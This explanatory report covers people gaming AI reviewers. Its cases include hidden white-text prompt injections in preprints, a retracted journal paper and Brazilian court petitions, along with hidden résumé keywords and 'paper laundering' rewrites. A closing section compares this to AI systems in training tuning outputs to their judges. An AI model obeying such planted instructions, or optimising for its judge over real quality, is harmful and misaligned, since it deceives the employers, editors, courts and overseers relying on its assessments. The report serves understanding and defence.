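# Submissions Optimized to Pass AI Reviewers and What They Mean for Scalable Oversight

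## How AI reviewers read documents, and how authors can influence them

An AI reviewer is a language model that scores, ranks or summarises a submitted document, or recommends a decision on it, with or without a human making the final decision. Employers use such models to screen résumés, and scientific conferences have begun to use them on papers. The submitter usually wants a good verdict and controls every word of the file. People have always written with their judges in mind, but a language model can take in text that no human sees on the page, and submitters can often test drafts on the same model, or a very similar one, before submitting.

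### From upload to verdict

Suppose an applicant for a bookkeeping job uploads a résumé as a PDF. A program called a parser extracts the text, and many systems then sort it into fields such as employer, dates and skills. The employer or its software vendor has already written standing instructions that describe the job and tell the model to score the candidate's fit. The system adds the résumé's text after those instructions and sends both to the model as a single input. The model returns a score, perhaps with a few lines of reasons. A recruiter may then open the original résumé, but when several hundred applicants are sorted by score, a low score can rule out an applicant before anyone has read their résumé.

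AI review of a scientific paper can take many steps. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the first conference-wide trial of official AI reviews, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran in 2025 for its 2026 meeting. A converter first turned each PDF into marked-up text, because the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable available model, received both versions and assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It drafted a review, critiqued the draft against the paper, and revised it. A second model, which never saw the paper, checked the reviews for problems such as leaked author names or offensive language, and the organisers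 read the ones it flagged.

The committee received the finished AI review, which had no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. Each stage of the AI review received the results of the earlier stages, so an early misreading could in principle affect later stages, although the self-critique was meant to catch such errors.

### Why the extracted text can differ from the page

Most of these documents arrive as PDFs, which keep separate information for a page's appearance and its text. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that a viewer displays a page by following drawing commands to paint shapes. A text extractor instead works out which letter each stored character code stands for, often from a table that has no effect on the painted shapes. This text information exists so that search, copying and accessibility tools work, but the PDF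 standard does not require it to match the displayed page.

White text on a white background is the simplest mismatch. A human sees an empty margin, but an extractor that ignores colour returns the hidden words along with the rest. Mismatches also arise by accident. The drawing commands in a file need not follow reading order, so text extracted from a two-column page can come out scrambled.

The gap between what people see in a file and what software extracts from it is older than language models. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden text in PDFs, cites earlier security research that made files look one way to people and another to online services. Much more now depends on the extracted text. Liu and Ming tested 25 kinds of mismatch on seven commercial AI services, and every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of them. Which mismatches worked depended more on the software that prepared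 the file than on the model, so two employers using the same model may be vulnerable to different tricks.

Reading images of the pages instead of the stored text narrows the gap between what the software reads and what a person sees, but does not always close it. Liu and Ming found a web service that withheld the extracted text from the model for short PDFs but included it for longer ones. AAAI's system gave GPT-5 the original PDF as well as the converted text. OpenAI's documentation, which Biswas and colleagues cite, describes PDF input as page images plus extracted text, which could presumably still have carried hidden words to the model.

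### Why a model can take content for instructions

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model has to process, so that the model departs from its operator's task. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the form's contents separately from the command, so that the database cannot treat them as a command.

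Language models don't separate instructions from the documents they read, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. When a recruiter asks a model to assess a résumé, the instructions and the résumé reach the model as one run of text, and the model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the résumé contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

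Developers try to separate the document from their instructions by enclosing it in special characters, labeling it as untrusted, or training the model to give the operator's words priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary. They may fall short partly because models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies leftover text that was never meant to cause harm, such as to-do notes and formatting hints, but can distract a model from its task just as deliberate injections do.

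Models often do not follow injected instructions, and the success rate varies a great deal with the model and the set-up. David C concludes that operators can make injection rarer and less damaging but may never be able to rule it out.

### Four ways to influence the verdict

The bookkeeper from the earlier example could try a hidden instruction, such as a line in white type asking the software to rank this application first. The prompts discovered in research papers in 2025 were of this kind.

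Hidden data contains no instructions. The bookkeeper adds the names of a dozen accounting packages they have never used, again in white, so that the model will count them as skills. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 90 percent of the injections in a large collection of real résumés consisted of data without explicit instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, passes on a likely explanation for why hidden data can be more reliable than hidden instructions. When a parser sorts the résumé into fields before scoring, an instruction has no obvious field to go in, whereas an invented skill goes in the skills field and counts toward the score.

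Self-praise doesn't have to be hidden. An experienced recruiter will skip over a phrase like "An exceptionally accurate bookkeeper, trusted by every client", but a model may give it some weight. ResumeShield cites experiments in which self-promotional text raised a candidate's rank when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. In those experiments, the benefit collapsed once the practice became widespread.

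Finally, the bookkeeper can reword the résumé to raise the model's score, leaving the jobs and dates unchanged. A chatbot scores the text against the advertisement, suggests new wording and scores it again, and the bookkeeper keeps the highest-scoring version. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) calls the fully automatic version of this, applied to scientific papers, "paper laundering" and puts its cost at about 25 cents a paper. A recruiter who compares the extracted text with the visible page will find nothing wrong, because the two match.

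### Gaming and improvement

A change that raises a document's score counts as improvement if it also raises the quality being judged, and as gaming if it doesn't. Hidden text is easy to classify as gaming, because words that human readers can't see don't improve a paper's science or a bookkeeper's arithmetic. It is much harder to tell whether rewriting is gaming or improvement.

Suppose an AI review lists a missing comparison with an older method as a weakness. An author who runs the comparison and reports the result has improved the paper. An author who instead adds a smooth but wrong sentence about why the comparison would be uninformative has gamed the reviewer if the model accepts it. Many edits fall between these two cases. A clearer proof is easier to check, and AAAI's system devoted a whole stage to presentation, so good writing counts for something under that system's criteria. The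 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) describes the reviewer's job more narrowly, as judging correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) and significance, so polish alone should count for little under its description.

Baumann and colleagues respond to the objection that laundering simply makes papers better. They grant that AI can help with grammar and readability, but argue that the procedure adds no experiments, that no human supervises the changes, and that the rewriting aims at the AI reviewer's preferences. This seems right, but it answers the objection only for someone who thinks a reviewer should reward nothing but the science. They also concede elsewhere that there is no ground truth for a paper's quality. An experimenter can therefore measure the change in score exactly, but has to estimate the change in quality by asking other judges,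 who have their own preferences.

Résumés are a harder case because the reviewer is judging the applicant, and rewording a résumé doesn't make anyone a better bookkeeper. Strictly, then, every edit that raises the score is gaming, even an honest one that fixes a parser's mistake, though few people would call that cheating. For résumés, it may be more sensible to ask whether the edit makes the score more accurate.

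Some institutions encourage authors to revise with AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave authors an AI tool for feedback on their 2026 papers before the deadline. ICML reports that in a survey with 869 responses, 92.1 percent of respondents said they would use it again. Much of that revision surely improved the papers. But if a feedback tool and a later AI reviewer favor the same qualities, authors who follow the tool's advice are tuning their papers to the reviewer, even if they don't intend to.

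### What submitters know about the reviewer

How well these methods work depends partly on what the submitter can find out. Zhang and colleagues assume a job applicant who knows little more than that employers use automated screening. The applicant cannot see the instructions or the parser, or send the system test documents. A hidden list of skills suits this applicant because it requires no knowledge of the model.

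A more patient submitter can practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real reviewer. This helps to the extent that different models judge alike, and there is some evidence that they do. In Baumann and colleagues' comparison, AI reviewers' scores correlated moderately with one another (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only weakly with human scores (0.15).

Authors can sometimes test a paper on the same model that will review it. AAAI's organisers named their model and described the stages of its review process, but withheld the exact prompts to make it harder for authors to tune papers or inject text in future rounds. An author could still build a rough copy of the reviewer from the published description. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions so that outsiders can audit them for bias. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict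 because the details auditors need would also help authors test their papers before submitting them.

### Why institutions use AI reviewers anyway

The main reason is volume. AAAI received about 15,000 submissions for its 2025 conference and roughly twice that for 2026. AAAI's organisers recall more than 30,000 abstract registrations for 2026, while *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives nearly 29,000 papers, probably because some registered abstracts never became papers. Of these, 22,977 went to full review. The conference had to recruit more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. In explaining its new submission limits for 2027, ICLR observes that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough qualified readers. AAAI's AI system reviewed every paper in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

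Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. About 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Respondents fairly consistently complained that AI reviews dwelt on minor issues, ran too long, made more technical mistakes than human reviews and judged novelty and significance poorly. Nearly half of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8 percent said that it had changed their view of the paper. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions for or against AI reviews may be over-represented.

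The organisers also planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a single prompt given the same task. The test included only flaws that nobody had tried to disguise, whereas some survey respondents worried that authors would write for the AI's preferences at the expense of the science. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference. Humans still make every decision, and reviewers see the AI review only after filing their own.

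Much AI reviewing happens without any such arrangement, when a reviewer hands a paper to a chatbot without saying so. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector over the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues put the total number of reviews at 75,800. Pangram sells the detector, so the result calls for some caution. In a check on reviews from 2022, the detector never mistook a fully human review for a fully AI-generated one. That check is weaker evidence about reviews that a person drafted and a model then heavily polished, some of which may have been classed as fully AI-generated. ICLR (2026), in its retrospective, calls the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect", and it passed flagged reviews to senior committee members instead of punishing anyone automatically.

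Even if the true share is somewhat lower, thousands of authors had a paper judged partly by an undisclosed model. Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, which suggests that some reviewers let the model judge the paper as well as write the review. The models in Verma's own experiment were also lenient. Given 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, four older OpenAI models accepted almost all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. This leniency is a separate fault from being easy to game, because it helps every submitter, including those who don't try to game the review.

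### The same problem in overseeing AI

In AI safety, scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too extensive or too hard for humans to check unaided, usually with help from other AI. For example, one model might write a large program, and a second might inspect it and report to the person in charge. This is much like the arrangement at AAAI, where there is too much material for too few experts and a model reads on their behalf. In both settings, the report is useful only if it reflects the quality of the work rather than its presentation. But a human author submits a few drafts and has a reputation to lose, while an AI system in training may produce a vast number of outputs and receive reward for whichever ones its judge rates highest. Evidence about résumés and conference papers may therefore carry over only in part, but it bears on what happens in either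 setting when the judged party can tune its documents to the judge.

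## Hidden text found in real papers, résumés and court filings

The first cases to draw wide attention came from science. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. All were on arXiv, the largest preprint server, and most were in computer science. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes Nikkei's account of the lead authors' 14 institutions, which included Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, and Columbia University in the United States. The authors hid the instructions in white text or type too small to read. Most of the instructions were short demands for praise.

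Other accounts give the number as 18, one more than Nikkei reported, but they refer to the same discovery. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) lists the 18 papers. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, found them when he checked Nikkei's report by searching arXiv for telltale phrases on 7 July 2025.

Ten of the 18 papers contained an instruction to write a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a more detailed outline, which listed strengths to praise and then trivial weaknesses to mention. A review that followed this outline would include some criticism and might look more natural than pure praise.

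Seven papers contained the same two sentences word for word, which suggests to Lin that most authors learned the trick from others. Seven of the entries on Lin's list are second or third versions of preprints, one of which was first posted in December 2022. Some authors may have added the hidden text while revising an older paper, perhaps for a new round of submissions.

Lin calls the count a lower bound and warns against reading it as a rate. A phrase search finds only the phrases someone thought to look for, and only in public copies of papers. Conference submission systems are closed to outsiders, so an author could hide text in the reviewers' copy and post a clean version on arXiv. Lin also searched four other preprint servers and looked for published papers through Google Scholar, but found no cases. The practice may not yet have spread from where it began, or it may have depended on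 knowledge and habits common in computer science.

### Were the prompts traps for lazy reviewers?

One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. According to iAfrica's summary of the Nikkei report, another, a Waseda professor, defended it as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI although conferences forbid it. On this view, the hidden text harms no one who follows the rules, because reviewers who read the paper themselves never see it and only those who give the paper to a chatbot get a distorted review.

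This defence has some merit. Lin accepts that a hidden prompt has no effect unless a reviewer or editor uses a language model, and Emi's estimates for ICLR suggest that many reviewers do. But Lin points out that the listed prompts all asked for something that would help the author. A real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for instance by making the model review a completely different paper.

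A hidden demand for praise is also a poor way to detect AI reviewers, because an author who receives a glowing review cannot tell whether a model obeyed the text or a human liked the paper. Even an author who felt sure would have to report a favourable review of their own work to expose the reviewer. Lin suggests that journals could plant harmless markers themselves, which would catch the same reviewers without changing the verdict.

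Lin now judges the authors less harshly. In the first version of the commentary, posted in July 2025, Lin called hidden prompts a new form of research misconduct and took their wording as a sign of intent to manipulate. In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* a year later, Lin calls them a "questionable research practice", a milder category, to avoid assuming intent. Lin now thinks motives probably ranged from naive copying to calculation. The later position seems sounder. The wording makes the purpose of the text plain enough, but an author who pasted in a colleague's two sentences may have given them little thought. Concealing text that favours its author is still objectionable, whatever the motive.

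### A retraction in 2026

When Lin searched in July 2025, no published, peer-reviewed paper seemed to contain a hidden prompt. In October 2026, the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper containing one. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) describes the prompt's instructions to ignore earlier orders, write a positive review immediately and leave out anything negative. The paper's five authors worked at Northeast Forestry University in China. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the paper on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation.

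Taylor & Francis then retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported on 19 November. Citing the news site Retraction Watch, Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) adds that, according to Taylor & Francis, the authors confirmed inserting the prompt into a revised manuscript. They had put it in white one-point type in the data-availability statement, a routine passage that few reviewers study closely.

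Journals usually ask for a revised version after reviewers have commented on the first one, so the authors had probably been through at least one round of review when they added the text. Their admission confirms that at least one group of authors submitted such text to a journal's reviewers, which the 2025 cases had left open. It does not establish that any reviewer gave the manuscript to a model, or that a model followed the instructions.

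The journal's checks did not stop the text either. Arsel told Jones that the final copyediting seemed to have failed, and saw the case as a symptom of wider problems: reviewers do not read the papers, authors game an increasingly ruthless system, and publishers automate critical steps.

Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) also describes another preprint, which Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found when he searched Google Scholar for injection prompts out of curiosity. One of its figures contained an instruction in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The preprint was on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found nothing the year before. The instruction called for a balanced but ultimately favourable review, which would be harder to recognise as manipulated than one with no criticism.

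The journal version of that paper has no such text box. The authors may have removed it, or it may have disappeared when someone prepared the figure for print. Either way, anyone searching only the published literature would have missed this case, much as Lin had predicted. Lin and Brown also searched only for instructions, so they would have missed any hidden data, such as invisible claims about a paper's results.

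### Court filings in Brazil

On 12 May 2026 a labour judge in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to AI systems in a petition. Brazilian courts use AI on a large scale to sort cases, summarise documents and draft text, and the national council for the labour courts has adopted Galileu, a tool from a regional labour court in the south, for the whole system. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of a state bar association, calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. A week before the ruling, CIJMG, an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts, had observed in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) that decisions on hidden prompts were still scarce.

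The petition in an ordinary employment dispute contained white text on a white background instructing any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other command the AI received. Defendants contest petitions, so the most likely target was a defence lawyer using a chatbot to draft the reply. In that case, the AI would have been the other side's assistant rather than a reviewer. Sagin thinks the text could also have affected a judge's draft.

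The defendant never responded to the claim, so the hidden text had no effect. The judge still fined the lawyers about 84,250 reais, which was 10 percent of the amount in dispute and half the legal maximum. The judge reasoned that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not anyone used AI on it. Brazilian law normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this rule protects lawyers' independence when they represent a client and does not cover sabotage of the judicial system.

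Accounts differ on how the text was found. The court that developed Galileu announced that the tool had identified the manipulation and alerted the judge, in a press release preserved in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). Sagin writes that the court noticed formal anomalies while analysing the document, then revealed the sentence by changing the text colour. Sagin also doubts that Brazilian courts generally have filters that catch such text automatically. Both accounts could be true if an alert from the software led the judge to look more closely. However, the court was reporting on its own tool, and one detection doesn't show how many hidden prompts Galileu misses.

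More cases followed within weeks. On 21 May the press reported that a civil court in São Paulo had ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition (Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, *Prompt injection em petições judiciais*, 2026). In June the Rondônia bar association suspended a lawyer as a precaution over hidden commands in a court document (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). In July a labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden prompt, according to an AI-generated summary (OECD, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System in Bahia*, 2026).

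This run of cases could mean that more lawyers were trying the trick, or that judges had started looking for it. The first fine was widely reported and may have encouraged both. Brazil is unusually well placed to find out. Sagin notes that a national repository already held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023. Plain text has no font color, so commands hidden in white type would be readable. Someone could search old filings for hidden commands and count them by year.

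### An "audit" in Connecticut

Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, describes a Connecticut case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer was suing a medical group, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. A filing from late July 2026 contained several notes in white three-point type directing any AI model that read the document to agree with it. The court had no AI for the notes to manipulate. Someone at the court noticed that two of the plaintiff's filings had more white space than the others and looked more closely. The plaintiff's later filings contained more hidden messages, some of which were clearly jokes.

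Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned the plaintiff in a 14-page decision. He noted that the court does not process documents with AI, but considered the attempt serious even if the plaintiff had not meant it seriously. He did not object to AI itself, and praised its value to people who cannot afford a lawyer. The hidden message was a problem because courts depend on each side being able to see and answer whatever the other says to influence the decision.

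The plaintiff told Koebler that the filing was an "audit" of the court's systems. The plaintiff argued that if the court used AI, the audit would confirm it, and if it didn't, nobody would ever discover the text. This is the trap defence again, with the same weakness, because an audit would work just as well with an instruction that did not favour the person conducting it. The plaintiff was also wrong that the text would go undiscovered without AI, since a person found it unaided.

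Every case so far came to light because someone searched for a familiar phrase, noticed an odd gap on a page or received an alert. The known cases therefore leave out submitters who hid their text more carefully or whom nobody checked. They prove that people hide text in several countries and for different kinds of reader, but counting them doesn't establish how common the practice is. Estimating that requires examining a large collection of documents that nobody had reason to suspect.

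### A count across nearly 200,000 résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched for hidden text in two sets of résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, with names and contact details removed. The first set held 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs, collected between July 2024 and November 2025. The second held 113,405 résumés, dating back to July 2019, from many employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases in which companies store and sort applications. A detector looked for text that a reader could not see, then used a language model to assess whether someone had hidden it on purpose.

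The detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about one in a hundred. The rate was 1.19 percent in the first set and 0.91 percent in the second. Zhang and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the practice is widespread and not limited to one group of applicants. But both sets come from one company's systems, so they are less independent than two studies by different firms would be.

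Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that about 1 percent of résumés, perhaps more, contain hidden text. They describe the 1 percent as a conservative lower bound, which is too confident. Their own manual check suggests that about 14 percent of the flags were false alarms, which would leave roughly 1,750 real cases if the error rate was the same in both sets. The figure is a lower bound only if the detector missed at least as many cases as it wrongly flagged, which it may have. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that had passed as clean, but that is a small sample for something this rare. If one in every hundred clean-looking résumés did contain hidden text, the true rate would be about twice the reported one, and a sample of that size would still contain no cases more than a third of the time.

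Many kinds of applicants hid text. Technology workers had the most flagged résumés in both sets, largely because there were so many of them; their rate was close to average. Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates, while managers had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition for entry-level jobs and the high stakes of executive ones might explain this. Applicants with master's degrees hid text somewhat more often than those with bachelor's degrees. Those with doctorates did so least often, but that finding rests on only a dozen flagged résumés across the two sets. None of these differences is large enough to help an employer guess who has hidden text.

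### A rise in 2024, then a fall

From late 2019 to late 2023, the rate in the older set stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent. It jumped to about 1.2 percent in both halves of 2024, then fell back to 0.67 percent by the second half of 2025. The newer set, which starts in July 2024, shows only the decline, from around 1.5 percent to about 1.0 percent. According to the study's abstract, prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years", which fits 2024 much better than 2025.

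The number of résumés with hidden text can rise while the rate falls, if total applications grow fast enough. For the newer set, hireEZ knew how many résumés arrived each month, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied each month's rate by that month's total and found that the estimated number with hidden text trended upward. A recruiter using the product would therefore see more manipulated résumés than before, even as the rate fell. Zhang and colleagues could not do the same calculation for the older set because they did not know how many résumés the employers' systems had received in total.

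Zhang and colleagues think the rate rose because applicants had learned the trick from publicity about prompt injection by 2024, and fell because they grew wary as employers learned to look for it. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The mix of applicants and employers in the data may also have changed from year to year. Applicants may have switched to ways of hiding text that the detector handles less well, or stopped hiding text and had a chatbot rewrite the visible page instead.

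### Hidden keywords are older than AI reviewers

Hidden data made up 90.5 percent of the flagged cases in the newer set and 95.7 percent in the older one. Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Others hid invented work experience, degrees and certificates, or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

By these percentages, only about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or seven in every ten thousand, contained hidden instructions to a model. Most of those combined several tricks, and over a quarter simply demanded something, such as that the model hire the applicant. Zhang and colleagues found none of the optimised gibberish that academic researchers generate by computer to steer a particular model. Instructions made up 9.5 percent of cases in the newer set and 4.3 percent in the older one, which the researchers see as a possible sign of growth. However, the résumés in the two sets also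 came from different sources, so the comparison is weak.

The 2019 résumés show why hidden data is so common. Few employers can have been screening applicants with language models three years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but employers did have software that extracted the text of a résumé and searched it for keywords. An applicant could paste the job's requirements into the margin in white, and the software would count them like any other words. Website owners had long used much the same trick on search engines.

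"Prompt injection" is a misleading name for the hidden text in these early résumés, because there was no prompt to inject it into. Zhang and colleagues include them because the text was relevant to hiring and deliberately concealed, which is a reasonable rule for a study of hidden text. But this means the headline figure covers more than attempts to influence language models. The rate was already 0.6 to 0.8 percent before employers widely used AI reviewers, and this older habit would account for half to two-thirds of the cases even at the peak in 2024. At most the remainder could be a response to language models, and some of that may have been ordinary keyword stuffing by people who had just heard of it.

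Hiding keywords in a résumé still worked after the screening software changed, partly because many systems still match keywords before any model sees the résumé. Papers are different because a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot is asking for an opinion, not a keyword count. That may be why the hidden text found in papers consists of instructions, although instructions are also what people searched for.

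### What a count of résumés leaves out

A survey asking applicants whether they had ever hidden text in a résumé could easily produce a much higher figure than a count of résumés containing hidden text. Suppose every applicant sends out 50 résumés in a year and hides keywords in two of them. All of the applicants would answer yes, but only 4 percent of the résumés would contain hidden text. Depending on how the question was worded, some people might also say yes because they had copied phrases from the job advertisement into the visible text, which a detector of hidden text ignores. Others might not admit to a practice that could lose them a job. It would also be important to know who paid for the survey and how they found the respondents, since a company that sells screening software benefits from alarming figures. The same caution applies in milder form to Zhang and colleagues, who worked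 with hireEZ and whose detectors are now part of its products. They have published their code, but privacy rules and contracts prevent them from releasing the résumés.

The count also includes only text that a human reader could not see. It misses visible self-praise and résumés that a chatbot has reworded twenty times to raise their scores. These methods may well be more common than hidden text, because they carry less risk.

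The study also does not show whether hiding text helped anyone. The résumés came without any record of who got an interview, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the tricks on working hiring systems, where they might have harmed real applicants. Interview records would be useful but would not settle the question, because applicants who hide text may be weaker, more desperate or more determined than average, and any of these could change their chances however the software handled the hidden words. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to submit the same résumé to the same system with and without the hidden text.

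## What is known about grant funders, patent offices and regulators

There is much less direct evidence of applicants manipulating AI reviewers for grants, patents and medicines than for papers and résumés. This is partly because funders keep applications confidential, especially unsuccessful ones, so outsiders can't search them for hidden text as Lin searched arXiv. The public record is mostly official documents, outcome data and news reports, which show where AI affects a decision and what an applicant could gain by influencing it, but little about what applicants have tried.

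### A filter trained on past winners and losers

The la Caixa Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, has published an unusually full account of its AI screening. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation tries to remove weak proposals before they reach its 200 or so expert reviewers. The foundation's main health research programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year from Spain and Portugal and offers up to €1 million over three years. Fewer than 7 percent of applicants succeed.

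The filter consists of three small language models built for biomedical text. The foundation trained them on the full text of earlier proposals and the scores human reviewers gave them. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8. If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees look at it. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes on to peer review like any other.

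In 2022 the foundation ran the filter in the background while every eligible proposal still went through ordinary review. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the human checkers would have kept 30 of those. One proposal that the models flagged and both checkers agreed to discard went on to win funding. If about 5 percent of applicants succeed, a random 116 proposals would have included about six winners, so the models did much better than chance.

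The checkers did less well. The foundation had mixed 13 unflagged proposals in with the flagged ones, and the checkers discarded one of the 13, which also went on to win funding. They knew that some of the proposals had not been flagged, but may still have expected most to be weak. Both missed winners looked very different from the projects that usually succeed.

When the filter went into real use in 2023, it flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The checkers kept 35 of these and rejected 63. Only one of the 35 reached the interview stage, and it did not win. In 2025, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the models flagged 122 of 714 applications, and the checkers kept 46 and rejected 76.

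It is now hard to tell how many good projects the filter removes. In the 2022 trial, discarded proposals still got a full review, which revealed mistakes, but proposals removed since then have not had one. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues also expect to use removed proposals as examples of the bottom group when they retrain the models each year. Human experts are supposed to check this data, but any mistake they miss could train the models to repeat it.

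### What an applicant could gain from fooling the filter

A hidden instruction to approve the proposal would probably be useless against these models. They were trained to classify text, not to follow instructions, so they would classify the instruction like any other text. The proposal's wording still matters a great deal, because the models have no explicit criteria and classify a proposal by its statistical resemblance to earlier ones.

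Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that someone might craft a nonsensical proposal that gets past the filter. They are not very worried, because peer reviewers would then reject it and lose only some time. This is a good answer for nonsensical proposals, but it is less reassuring for a mediocre but coherent proposal reworded to resemble past winners, because the human reviewers who see it next are the same kind of people whose scores trained the models.

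The foundation's efforts to explain its decisions could help such an applicant. Its developers built a tool that scores each section of a proposal separately and recalculates the overall score with that section left out. They hope eventually to share this feedback with applicants. In one published example, removing the section on ethical and social issues raised the proposal's score. An honest applicant might respond by thinking harder about ethics, but cutting the section to the minimum the funder requires would be quicker and would raise the score without changing the research.

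### Half the proposals rejected by AI

Fooling a filter has larger consequences when no human looks at what it rejects. In June 2026 CRANE, a British network for cybersecurity research, invited proposals for small projects and had about £580,000 to award. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funds the network. In its call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that they could use AI to write their proposals and that the network might use AI in "initial assessment". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

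Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (25 September 2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before any human read them. Its *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (5 October 2026) reported that CRANE had agreed to reassess every application after a backlash from academics.

CRANE had warned applicants about AI, but the same document promised that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against the published criteria. Most applicants would reasonably have taken this to mean that a person would read theirs. The call had asked for research on protecting AI decision tools from manipulation and keeping meaningful human control over them.

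La Caixa's filter removed about 13 percent of proposals in 2023, after two people had checked each one. A filter that removes half must reject many proposals that are close to average, where small differences in wording are most likely to decide the result. A CRANE applicant who knew about the filter would have had a strong reason to give a chatbot their drafts and CRANE's published criteria, and the rules on AI use would have allowed this.

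Later human review also prevents only some of the damage. If a filter passes a fixed share of applications, each weak proposal that games the filter displaces another. The panel can still reject the weak proposal, but it can't consider the displaced one because the filter has already removed it.

### How well models agree with grant reviewers

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested how closely AI scores match expert ones. UKRI gave them 2,267 applications from four 2023 funding calls, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. They also received the scores given by the original reviewers, who each read individual proposals, and by members of the panels that later compared the shortlisted ones. Because the data were sensitive, the researchers could only use models that ran in a secure environment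 cut off from the internet.

The best of the six models tested was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, with its scores averaged over ten differently worded prompts. Its ranking of the proposals correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and at 0.17 with the panel members'. Given two proposals, it would pick the one that reviewers preferred between 57 and 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

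If a funder used a model this weak to reject half of its applications, it would reject about two in five of the proposals that reviewers placed in the top half, assuming the model's and the reviewers' scores both roughly follow a bell curve. CRANE's tool may have been much better or worse.

The reviewers also agreed little with one another. Scores from two reviewers of the same proposal correlated at only 0.24, while Gemma's scores correlated with individual reviewers' scores at 0.19. If each reviewer's score reflects a shared expert view plus that reviewer's own random error, a single reviewer's scores would correlate with the shared view at about 0.5, and Gemma's at a little under 0.4. By this measure, Gemma is only somewhat worse than one human reviewer.

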